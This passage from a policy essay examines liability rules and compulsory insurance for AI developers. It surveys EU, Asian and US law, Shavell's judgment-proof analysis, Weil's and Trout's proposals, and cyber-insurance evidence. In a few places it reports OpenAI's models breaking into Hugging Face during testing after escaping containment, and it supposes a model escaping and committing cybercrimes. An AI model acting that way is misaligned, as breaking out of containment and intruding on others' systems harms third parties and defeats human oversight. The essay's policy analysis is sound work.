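The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive, and the new version applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without any proof of carelessness, and it explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business. Victims can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and the destruction of personal files and other non-professional data.

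If the hardware shop were in France, the neighbour could argue that the chatbot was defective and claim for the car from the software company. The liability cap in the shop's contract would not protect the company. A customer who only lost money after a wrong answer, or a job applicant who suffered discrimination, could not claim under the directive. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim may be able to sue the product's importer or the developer's authorised representative in Europe.

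The directive does not require any of these companies to carry insurance. Countries may set up schemes to compensate victims when the liable party is insolvent or no one can be held liable, preferably without public money, but they do not have to. The revision also removed countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items. A developer may therefore owe far more than the Parliament's €2 million, without having to show that it could pay even that much.

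The EU's AI Act contains one insurance requirement, which applies to "notified bodies", the independent organizations that check some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. These bodies must carry liability insurance for their work unless the state takes on the liability. The Act does not require the companies whose systems they check to carry insurance.

### Encouragement in Asia

Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, imposes strict liability but leaves insurance voluntary. According to Rahmat Lim's *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), if a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone has followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim and can then seek reimbursement from the appropriate party. The deployer owes nothing if the victim deliberately caused all the damage or, in most cases, if the damage resulted from an emergency or an event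 outside anyone's control. If an outsider hijacks the system, the outsider is liable, along with any deployer or supplier whose fault allowed the hijacking.

The law does not require insurance for this liability. In the English translation from Báo Chính phủ, the government's news service, providers and deployers of high-risk systems "are encouraged to take out civil liability insurance or apply other measures". A rural clinic that used an AI diagnostic tool correctly could therefore owe a patient damages for the tool's mistake, and have neither insurance nor savings. The clinic's right to reimbursement would be little help to the patient if the supplier was abroad and disputed the claim for years. The government still has to issue detailed regulations under this part of the law, so the terms could become more specific.

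China also chose to encourage insurance, with guidelines in March 2026 that promote cover for AI.

Kazakhstan's AI law does not itself require liability insurance, although press coverage said it did. The lower house's September 2025 text, Mazhilis's *On Artificial Intelligence*, made AI liability insurance explicitly voluntary. The Senate sent the bill back with changes, and Kupbayeva's *Kazakhstan's Parliament passes Artificial Intelligence law* described one of them as "the introduction of mandatory liability insurance". But the Senate had removed the word "voluntary" without adding a duty to insure. The official English version of the final law, Adilet's *On Artificial Intelligence*, only provides for insurance "in accordance with the laws of the Republic of Kazakhstan". It doesn't name who must insure or for how much, so any obligation would have to come from another statute.

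Under Kazakhstan's current law, even compulsory insurance might seldom pay out. Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, point out that the Civil Code has no special rules for damage caused by autonomous AI, so courts will probably apply the general law, under which a victim normally has to prove fault. The two lawyers consider it "virtually impossible" to prove the fault of a particular programmer or owner when the harm comes from complex machine learning. They also note that the law doesn't define an AI developer, which makes it harder to tell whose insurance should pay. If they are right, Kazakhstan would need to change its liability rules before an insurance requirement could help victims much.

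### The United States: more lawsuits, or fewer

US law has required nuclear plant operators to carry liability coverage since 1957, but it has no equivalent requirement for AI developers. The Trump administration has preferred to rely on existing liability law rather than create new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks support holding developers financially responsible for the safety of their products. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's new AI task force warned companies to report incidents immediately and to "remedy any and all harm".

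Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak, and that few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes damage or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said it is still legally unsettled whether a developer must keep its models from contributing to harm. An insurer asked to cover a developer would have to guess how courts will rule on that question, as well as how often the developer's models will cause harm.

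A month later the task force changed its approach. At a White House meeting on 12 November, officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for at least 12 months, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). They argued that fear of punishment was discouraging companies from sharing important information. The advice concerns action by regulators and does not stop injured people from suing, so Hugging Face's legal position would be unchanged if it wanted damages from OpenAI. Insurers might benefit if more companies reported incidents and the agencies passed on what they learned.

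Several members of Congress want to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would help third parties sue AI developers, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as a way for people harmed by AI to seek damages. A bipartisan group of senators went further and called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Insurers generally won't pay criminal fines, so insurance could cover only the civil liability.

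The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems. It would treat AI systems as products and stop developers from using contracts to waive or unreasonably limit their liability. That could help the hardware shop, whose contract lets it recover only $3,000 from its supplier. The bill would also require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States whom victims could serve with legal papers, but it wouldn't require any developer to show that it could pay damages.

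Two further proposals, Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, have not become law. Both would create a federal AI regulator with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

If the shop and its insurer could not pay the full award to the family whose house burned down, making it easier to sue the shop would not get the family the rest. A right to sue the developer would help more if the developer was a large company, but it might be worth nothing against a start-up with little money and no insurance. Wider liability gives companies a stronger reason to buy insurance voluntarily, but that reason is weakest for companies with little to lose.

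Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would protect developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly, provided that they had published safety and transparency reports. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. If a careless developer's model seriously injured 110 people, neither the developer nor its liability insurer would owe the victims anything, whereas if it injured 90, they could sue and the insurer might pay them. Supporters can argue that no company could pay for such a disaster anyway and that publishing safety plans may help prevent one, but victims would lose even the compensation that the developer and its insurers could have afforded.

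The table compares the main rules and proposals. "None" means that the measure itself sets no requirement.

| Rule | Who is bound | Harm covered | Minimum sum | Proof of cover or funds | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia: Law 169-FZ | Companies and sole traders in experimental regimes | Harm to others' life, health or property | None; left to each programme | Left to each programme | In force since 5 January 2025 |
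| California: self-driving vehicle rules | Manufacturers that test or deploy the vehicles | Death, injury, property damage | $5 million | Insurance, surety bond or self-insurance | In force |
| Britain: Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 | Motor insurers, which pay victims first | Death, injury, property damage | Unlimited for injury; £1.2 million for property | Ordinary compulsory motor insurance | In force for vehicles the government recognises as self-driving |
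| EU: Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturers of medical devices, including software | Harm from defective devices | "Sufficient", with no figure | Financial coverage of any suitable kind | In force |
| EU: Parliament's 2020 proposal | Operators of high-risk AI | Death, injury, property damage, some financial loss | Enough for ceilings of €2 million and €1 million | Liability insurance | Never became law |
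| EU: revised Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | Death, injury, damage to private property or data | None | None | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Vietnam: AI law | Deployers of high-risk AI must compensate; insurance is voluntary | Damage from high-risk AI | None | None | In force since 1 March 2026 |
| Kazakhstan: AI law | Nobody has to insure under this law | Damage from AI systems | None | None | In force since 18 January 2026 |
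| United States: AI LEAD Act | Developers and some deployers would be liable | Harm from defective AI systems | None | None | Bill, introduced in September 2025 |

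## The case for making developers carry insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Gabriel Weil, 2026) and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Cristian Trout, 2025) argue that the law should require leading AI developers to carry liability insurance. Weil is a law professor at the University of Houston. Trout was the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* and works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the 2025 article. Such insurance would depend on developers being liable for harm, which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues called for in 2023. They wanted companies to be "legally liable for harms from their frontier AI systems", meaning the most capable ones, if the companies could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the harm (Insurance Journal, 2023). The economic argument for adding insurance to liability long predates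 the AI industry.

### Why a developer might turn down a worthwhile precaution

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how companies behave when they can't pay in full for the harm they cause. A company with $30,000 loses everything whether a court orders it to pay $30,000 or $100,000, so it has no financial reason to avoid the extra $70,000 in liability.

Suppose an AI developer has $20 billion, and its models have a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that would cost other people $100 billion. Better containment would cost $300 million a year and cut the chance to 0.5 percent. The expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, would fall from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so the containment is worth paying for. But the developer can't lose more than the $20 billion it has, so its own expected loss would fall only from $200 million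 a year to $100 million. If it cared only about money, it wouldn't spend $300 million to save $100 million.

The company wouldn't choose to buy full insurance either. An accurate premium for $100 billion of cover would be $1 billion a year, and $800 million of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell's model predicts that a company in this position will buy no cover unless it strongly dislikes risk, which is the argument for making insurance compulsory.

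Now suppose the law requires insurance, and that the insurer pays claims first and the developer then pays from its own assets. Suppose also that the insurer can see whether the developer has taken the precaution and prices the policy accurately. The table shows how much the developer would save each year by taking the precaution, ignoring the small effect of the premium on its assets.

| Required cover | Fall in premium | Fall in developer's own expected loss | Total saving | Takes the $300 million precaution? |
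| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | $100 million | $100 million | No |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million | $150 million | No |
| $40 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $300 million | Yes, just |
| $80 billion | $400 million | $100 million | $500 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | $500 million | None | $500 million | Yes |

A $10 billion insurance requirement would get victims more money after an accident, but it wouldn't make this accident any less likely, because the developer would change its decision only if the required cover reached $40 billion.

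All of this depends on the insurer knowing whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't tell, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the developer saves only the amount in the third column. With $100 billion of cover that amount is zero, so the developer would have less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance. Shavell expected insurers to be better at checking equipment than behaviour. For example, it is easier for an inspector to confirm that a test machine has no internet connection than to confirm that staff take its alarms seriously.

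Even an insurer that can't judge safety might stop a project that should not go ahead. Suppose a developer's models earn $600 million a year. The expected harm to everyone is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $200 million, so without insurance it carries on. If it had to pay a $1 billion premium, it would stop. Trout makes a similar point about AI: premiums based on rough measures, such as the scale of a company's operations, may not make the company more careful but can still discourage it from doing too much.

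A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) compared the two policies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Insurance does better if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, because an asset requirement keeps out companies with too little money but doesn't make the others more careful. If insurers can't observe care, the asset requirement may do better, because it doesn't give companies a reason to be less careful. Kim and Koh changed one assumption in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, so that care reduced the size of an accident and not its probability. They found that banning judgment-proof people from the activity entirely could then be best.

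Shavell also thought that these requirements tend to be undesirable when a company's victims are its own customers. Customers who know about a risk will pay less for the product, which gives the company a reason to make it safer. Third parties can't influence the company this way, so the argument for compulsory cover is much stronger when the victim is a third party like Hugging Face than when it is a business that knowingly bought an unreliable chatbot.

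Trout assessed which AI developers are judgment-proof by asking whether a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers might cover for any one company, would bankrupt them. It almost certainly wouldn't bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. It could well have bankrupted many of the start-ups, judging by their finances in mid-2025. A company with $200 billion would take the precaution in the example even without insurance, because it would have to pay for the whole accident itself. Trout had previously treated judgment-proofness as the main reason for compulsory cover and was surprised to conclude that it wasn't. A big enough catastrophe would still exceed any developer's means, as Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out, but it would also exceed any insurer's.

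Trout now relies more on other reasons why developers may take too little care. They are racing for market share, and safety research is expensive while much of its benefit goes to rivals. One company's disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation, but that company would bear only part of the damage. Founders of successful start-ups also tend to be optimists, and the developers who move fastest may be those who most underestimate the danger. An insurance premium makes developers pay this year for the risk of a remote and disputed loss.

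An insurer that covered every leading developer would also gain from research that made all of them safer. In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout compares this to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. Fireproofing one house also protects the houses next door, so the homeowner gets only part of the benefit, while the insurer saves money on all of them.

These reasons are plausible but harder to test than Shavell's arithmetic. Even if they do make developers careless, an insurer may not know what developers should do differently.

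### What an insurer could do about safety

Suppose the law required the $20 billion developer to buy $10 billion of cover. Before offering a policy, an insurer would inspect the company, using its own engineers or an outside firm. Weil suggests that the insurer look at the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer makes its models available.

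If the inspectors find that the developer tests its models' hacking skills on machines with a route to the open internet, the insurer can refuse to cover the company until it closes that route. The insurer can set conditions like this without knowing the exact probability of an accident. Trout notes that some cyber insurers already require multi-factor authentication, where staff need more than a password to log in, and suggests that AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model).

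Next the insurer sets the premium. If the safeguards cut the yearly chance of the accident from 1 to 0.5 percent, an accurate premium for $10 billion of cover falls from $100 million to $50 million. A developer that won't let the inspectors see enough to judge its safeguards would pay extra for the uncertainty. Weil favors this surcharge because developers can reduce it most cheaply by becoming easier to inspect. With a deductible, the developer would still lose money in an accident.

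The insurer keeps monitoring the developer after selling the policy, because it would still have to pay for an accident. It can require the developer to fix new faults by a deadline and end the cover if the developer refuses. If the law also forbids uninsured development, a developer that loses its cover would have to stop work or find another insurer.

Weil proposes one-year policies that cover the whole company, not each model, in response to critics who object that AI changes too quickly for insurance contracts to keep up. Minor updates would need no new agreement. A major training run would trigger re-underwriting, in which the insurer reassesses the risk and can change the terms or the price. A decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it) would also trigger it, as would the discovery of abilities the insurer had not assessed.

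To prevent accidents that happen before a model's release, the insurer would need access during training and testing, when developers are most secretive. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so an inspection just before release would have come too late.

After an accident, the insurer can investigate and refuse to pay if the developer broke the policy's conditions. This gives the developer a strong reason to comply, but a refusal would also hurt the victims. A compulsory scheme could avoid this by requiring the insurer to pay the victims anyway and then recover the money from the developer.

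These are things an insurer could do. Insurers in other industries have not always done them.

### An insurer in place of a hired auditor

Several American proposals would have government-licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations, check AI developers against safety goals. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 would require the largest developers to hire them. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five such bodies, whose certificates would help a developer in court but not fully protect it. California's SB 813, which failed, would have given developers protection from liability if they met a private body's standards.

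Weil objects that the developer would usually choose and pay the organisation that checks it. If one organisation were strict, the developer could go to a more lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the financial crisis of 2008, when companies that issued securities shopped around for favourable ratings. A government could revoke the licences of lenient organisations, but it would need enough expertise to know when they were wrong. Weil points out that governments want to outsource the work because they lack that expertise.

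The developer would choose and pay its insurer too, so an insurer also has a reason to please it. But an insurer loses money if it is too generous. Suppose an auditor and an insurer both put a developer's yearly chance of a $10 billion accident at 0.5 percent when it is really 1 percent. The auditor collects its fee and owes nothing more unless someone sues it. The insurer must pay the $10 billion if the accident happens, and it is charging $50 million a year for a risk that should cost $100 million.

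This is a good argument, but it is weaker for rare accidents than for common ones. Even if an accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the insurer has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim. Its managers could spend a decade winning customers with prices that were too low and retire before anyone discovered the mistake.

Weil concedes that if a catastrophe would cost far more than the insurer owns, the insurer is judgment-proof too, and has no more reason than a paid auditor to get the risk right. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Without these measures, the government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed the usual rules. But somebody has to recognise a false assessment,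 so the measures bring back some of the need for government expertise that Weil hoped to avoid.

Weil also expects precautions against ordinary losses to make catastrophes less likely. The Hugging Face break-in involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, which could also contribute to a catastrophe. Weil's expectation seems right for an AI system that escapes human control, but less clearly so for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, since an insurer could spend years handling claims about hacking and bad advice without learning much about biology.

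### Choices in designing a requirement

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned a group advising California that insurance probably won't work without liability. If one law made every developer buy $2 billion of cover while another protected developers from most claims over disasters, as Illinois's SB 3444 would, insurers would expect to pay very little for disasters. They could then sell the cover cheaply to careful and careless developers alike. Weil and Arnold therefore oppose giving developers legal protection in return for publishing information or letting outsiders evaluate their models. They would let businesses divide liability between themselves by contract, but not for harm to third parties, who never had a chance to negotiate.

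Weil (2024) argued in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main tool of AI policy. Three other scholars described liability as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrived.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) gives the most detailed plan for combining liability with insurance, borrowing from the rules for American nuclear power. The plan covers "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer of a frontier model would bear strict, exclusive and limited liability for these events and would have to insure against it.

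Suppose an AI agent that helps run a power grid causes a blackout, and other people lose $50 billion. Because liability is strict, the victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless. Because it is exclusive, they can claim only from the developer, not from the power company that deployed the agent. Because it is limited, the developer owes no more than a maximum set by law.

Trout argues that a legal limit on liability favors developers less than it seems to, because bankruptcy already limits what they pay. If the developer has $20 billion and no insurance, the victims of the blackout can collect at most $20 billion. With a legal limit of $50 billion and compulsory insurance up to that limit, they could collect everything they lost. Trout also argues that unlimited liability would make premiums unaffordable, and that a limit far above, say, $200 billion would mainly discourage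 development without making it safer. But according to Trout's later article, insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company, so a $200 billion limit would leave a large gap for the developer or the government to cover.

Exclusive liability reduces legal disputes and saves insurers from covering the same accident under several companies' policies. Trout defends it by arguing that developers can usually prevent these accidents more cheaply than deployers, especially as AI systems become more autonomous. But a power company that switched off the agent's safeguards would owe the blackout's victims nothing. The developer's insurer could require the developer to impose safety rules on its customers, but somebody would also have to enforce those rules.

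Supporters of liability disagree about whether it should be strict. Bengio and colleagues asked for liability for harms that companies could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, which is closer to a fault rule. Shavell showed that a fault rule can give a judgment-proof company a stronger reason to take care, because a careful company then owes nothing. If the precaution in the earlier example cost $150 million, the developer would refuse it under strict liability, because it would save the developer only $100 million. Under a fault rule, the developer would accept it, because taking care would remove its entire $200 million expected loss. But the victims of any accident that still happened would get nothing.

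Trout prefers strict liability for a different reason. A liability insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by helping its customers avoid blame for them, for example by hiding damaging information. If the customer is liable regardless of fault, prevention becomes the better investment.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. That worry seems most serious for customers, who may pay for the developer's insurance through higher prices. It seems less serious for bystanders such as the neighbour whose car burned in the hardware shop fire, who paid nothing for the chatbot.

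Trout thinks a broad requirement, like the one the European Parliament proposed in 2020, would do little for safety. With policies of around $100 million spread over many companies, insurers would have little reason to study any one company closely. Insurers could also exclude catastrophes, and the richest developers could comply through captives, which are insurers they own themselves.

Trout's alternative applies only to the few developers with the most advanced models, and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial rating. The policy could not exclude dangers that insurers normally leave out, such as chemical and biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. A captive insurer that covered only its parent company would not meet the requirement.

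The narrow version concentrates on the accidents that customers and ordinary business pressures do least to prevent. It wouldn't help the shop's neighbour, or a job applicant whom a biased hiring tool rejected. They would still depend on whatever cover the shop or the employer had chosen to buy. So a government that mainly wanted to compensate victims might reasonably prefer the broad version, even if it did less for safety.

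A narrow requirement also needs a clear boundary. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident" and how much cover each level of severity needs. Trout's 2025 article gives the example of a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. Seven months later, OpenAI's models did something similar when they broke into Hugging Face, but the known damage was modest. Lawyers could argue at length over whether the break-in "easily could have" been a catastrophe.

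The $2 billion figure does not fit well with the argument about judgment-proof companies. In the earlier example, $2 billion of cover would raise the developer's saving from $100 million to $110 million, still far less than the $300 million cost of the precaution. The requirement would therefore have to rely mainly on the insurer's power to refuse cover. That power depends on the developer being unable to find a more lenient insurer, which may be why Trout favours having only one.

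Trout doesn't expect ordinary insurers to offer such large policies. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk, but the market would probably fail much above $500 million. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, Trout would have the government threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool research.

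### Cost, newcomers and politics

Weil thinks an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford premiums in proportion to its risks. He says the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it can't pay. That follows from Shavell's argument if the premium is close to the expected harm, but it may not be. Trout reports that insurers would charge about 6 to 10 percent of the coverage limit each year for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At 10 percent, the $40 billion of cover in the example would cost $4 billion a year, while an accurate premium would be $400 million without the precaution and $200 million with it. Insurers who didn't understand a project might charge enough to stop it, even if its benefits easily exceeded its risks.

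Newcomers would find the cost hardest to bear. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost between $120 million and $200 million a year, a great deal for a start-up with $1 billion. Shavell argued that a company with good prospects could borrow the money for its premium, so compulsory insurance needn't keep out worthwhile businesses. That, too, holds only if the premium is accurate. Trout suggests requiring insurance only of the leading developers or, if smaller ones are included, increasing the required cover with their activity. But small developers are also the most likely to be judgment-proof, so exempting them would leave out some of the companies for which the original argument is strongest.

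Trout would bar captive insurers partly to protect competition, because otherwise the largest developers could insure themselves while others struggled to find cover. But if the leading developers owned a mutual that was the only insurer satisfying the law, they could make it expensive for a new rival to join. Trout's 2024 paper suggests regulating premiums if a single insurer abuses its position.

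Liability for AI companies has gained political support. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026), Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, quotes the Republican senator Josh Hawley's demand to make AI companies "liable for whatever bad stuff their bots do". Marcus agrees with Hawley but complains that some libertarians on the right now use liability as an argument against regulation. Trout sees a similar danger that private checks will discourage governments from building their own expertise, though insurers' standards sometimes become the basis for later laws. Neither Trout nor Weil proposes insurance as a complete substitute for public oversight.

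The debate over AI liability has continued in Europe since the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new attempt.

People can support liability without supporting compulsory insurance. Weil argues that the step between them is small, because drivers, contractors and nuclear operators already have to show that they can pay for the harm they might cause. Congress could add an insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act's system of licensed verifiers, but the bill has not passed even without one. Trout's plan could be even harder to enact, because it might force insurers to sell cover and developers to buy it when neither wants to.

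## Whether insurers make their customers safer

Insurers have made their customers safer in some industries but not others. The best studies suggest that insurers reduce accidents when they can cheaply check whether a customer has taken a precaution that works, and charge more if it hasn't. Cyber insurance, the kind closest to AI insurance, has mostly lacked those conditions.

### The sceptics' argument

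Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two American law professors, coined the term "regulation thesis" for the idea that insurers act as private regulators, and Trout counts them among its critics. They object that much of what looks like regulation only offsets risk that insurance creates. For example, a factory might have ten accidents a year without insurance, but fourteen once it is insured because it takes less care. If the insurer then sends an inspector and accidents fall to twelve, the factory still has two more than it would have had without insurance.

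Abraham and Schwarcz likewise see deductibles as a gap in the insurance, not as a regulatory tool. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour more than its size suggests. Abraham had already discussed the underlying conflict between paying victims and keeping policyholders careful in *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* (2005).

Competition can also discourage insurers from investing in safety. Suppose an insurer pays for research and discovers that a machine guard costing $2,000 a year would cut a warehouse's expected claims by $5,000 a year. It requires the guard and lowers the premium by $3,000, so the warehouse gains $1,000 and the insurer gains $2,000. The next year, a rival that did no research sees the guard and offers a premium another $1,000 lower. The first insurer has to match the offer or lose the customer, so it may never recover the cost of its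 research.

Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that each insurer gains in the short term when its own customers become safer, but that insurers as a group need risk to stay in business and so have a long-term interest in keeping it high. This argument seems weaker where the law requires insurance. Trout thinks insurers with a guaranteed market would be happy to see the risk fall almost to zero.

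Some liability insurers have also worked harder to help customers avoid blame than to prevent harm. Shauhin Talesh found in a 2015 study, which Trout cites, that insurers selling employment practices coverage mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits and did little to promote fair workplaces. An employer with a biased hiring tool could follow such advice by rewriting its rejection letters and keeping fewer records while still using the tool.

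### What happened in cyber insurance

Schwarcz has since applied these doubts to AI with Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at the Fletcher School. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), they expect AI insurance to repeat the history of cyber insurance, which in their view helps companies cover the costs of attacks but does little to prevent them.

In 2002 California passed a law that required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Many of those people sued, and insurers began to sell cover for the lawsuits. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, put the average company's legal costs after a breach at $1.07 million, slightly more than the $990,000 it spent detecting and investigating it.

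By 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security wanted the cyber insurance market to grow because it thought insurers would improve security. Insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and offer discounts for them. They could also update their demands at each annual renewal, while a government might need years to pass one regulation.

Most cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires to assess customers' security. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication and still have forgotten to switch it on for a few old accounts. Insurers could have sent engineers to check, but brokers and customers pressed them to keep assessments light, and a customer who disliked an intrusive inspection could go to a competitor. Most insurers ended up setting premiums by revenue and industry. A hospital that spent $500,000 on better security would therefore pay about the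 same premium as a careless hospital of the same size.

Insurers also learned less from claims than officials had hoped. The lawyers whom insurers provide to a company after an attack sometimes don't want a record of which defences were missing, because people suing the company could obtain it. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that some even stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company. This makes the company less likely to lose in court but more likely to repeat the mistake. Insurers have also been slow to pool the data they do have, though in late 2025 Trout knew of two consortiums that were beginning to share some of it.

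In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, rose far more than insurers had expected. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Cyber policies that reimburse ransoms may encourage attacks. A criminal who knows that an insurer will pay can demand more, and each payment makes the next attack more attractive. Economists call this third-party moral hazard, because the insurance changes the behaviour of someone outside the contract. Kidnap insurance creates the same danger, but insurers in that market have made serious efforts to limit it. Scholars cited by Trout think they managed this because so few insurers sell the cover. A few companies can presumably hold ransoms down together more easily than dozens can.

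Trout thinks cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously, partly with the help of cloud companies, and have largely agreed on some defences to require, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard.

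This is reasonable evidence that insurers changed what companies do, but neither source measures whether insured companies now suffer fewer successful attacks than they would have without insurance. Trout adds that cyber insurance is profitable, which is compatible with Schwarcz and Wolff's argument. They say that pricing by revenue and industry may keep insurers solvent but gives customers no reason to improve their security.

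### What the sceptics expect for AI, and what they want

A second article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025), argues that many AI risks will be even harder for insurers to reduce. If a criminal uses an AI tool to write malware, the victim's insurer may never discover that AI was involved. Most insurers don't employ people who can audit an AI system, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work best. Cyber insurers could at least build up expertise in a single product, whereas AI losses fall under many kinds of policy.

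Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars because crashes are frequent and hard to hide. They also accept that insurers can price narrow performance guarantees, such as Munich Re's.

They cite a statistic that gives some support to the other side. In a 2025 IBM study, 13 percent of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those companies had no access controls on their AI systems. This doesn't show how much such controls help, because companies that avoided a breach may have lacked them too. But if the controls do help, an insurer could require them now, without waiting for experts to agree on how to make AI safe in general.

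Schwarcz and Wolff want the law to require companies to report AI harms, and to audit and test their systems before anything goes wrong. They approve of California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, which requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. The law caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people, so it relies much more on disclosure than on punishment.

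Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators will struggle with many of the questions that insurers do. They mainly want governments to start collecting information earlier than they did for cyberattacks. President Biden signed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents only in 2022, twenty years after California's breach law. Schwarcz and Wolff blame the delay on misplaced faith in insurers. Trout also welcomes SB 53's reporting rules. Both sides therefore agree that insurers need better information, but they disagree about how much insurers would do with it.

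### How insurers can profit from safety

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, also law professors, argued the opposite in a 2012 article, condensed in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*. They argue that competition pushes insurers towards safety, because an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can offer a lower price and win customers. The first insurer in the warehouse example did this, but Abraham and Schwarcz would point out that a rival copied it a year later. Which effect is stronger depends on how long the first insurer keeps its advantage and how much the research cost.

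Insurers can get around the copying problem by paying for research together. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings, some stricter than the government's. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers also founded Underwriters Laboratories, which sets standards for electrical equipment, in 1894.

Lojack is a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Like the fireproofing in Trout's neighbourhood example, it also protects other people, because it deters thieves from stealing their cars. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that insurers often give Lojack owners a 20 percent discount.

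They also describe a cheaper way to use questionnaires, in which the insurer accepts most answers as true and investigates only customers who later make a claim. If a customer lied about something important, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. This gives customers a good reason to be honest, but it doesn't help when a company has forgotten about its old accounts.

Ben-Shahar and Logue don't think every insurer can make its customers safer. A health insurer rarely knows which power tools its customers own, but the toolmaker's liability insurer can inspect the design, the factory and the warnings. Similarly, an AI developer's insurer is better placed to inspect a model than the insurer of a shop that rents it.

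Most of their examples show insurers trying to reduce risk. Far fewer studies have measured whether accidents fell as a result.

### What the studies measured

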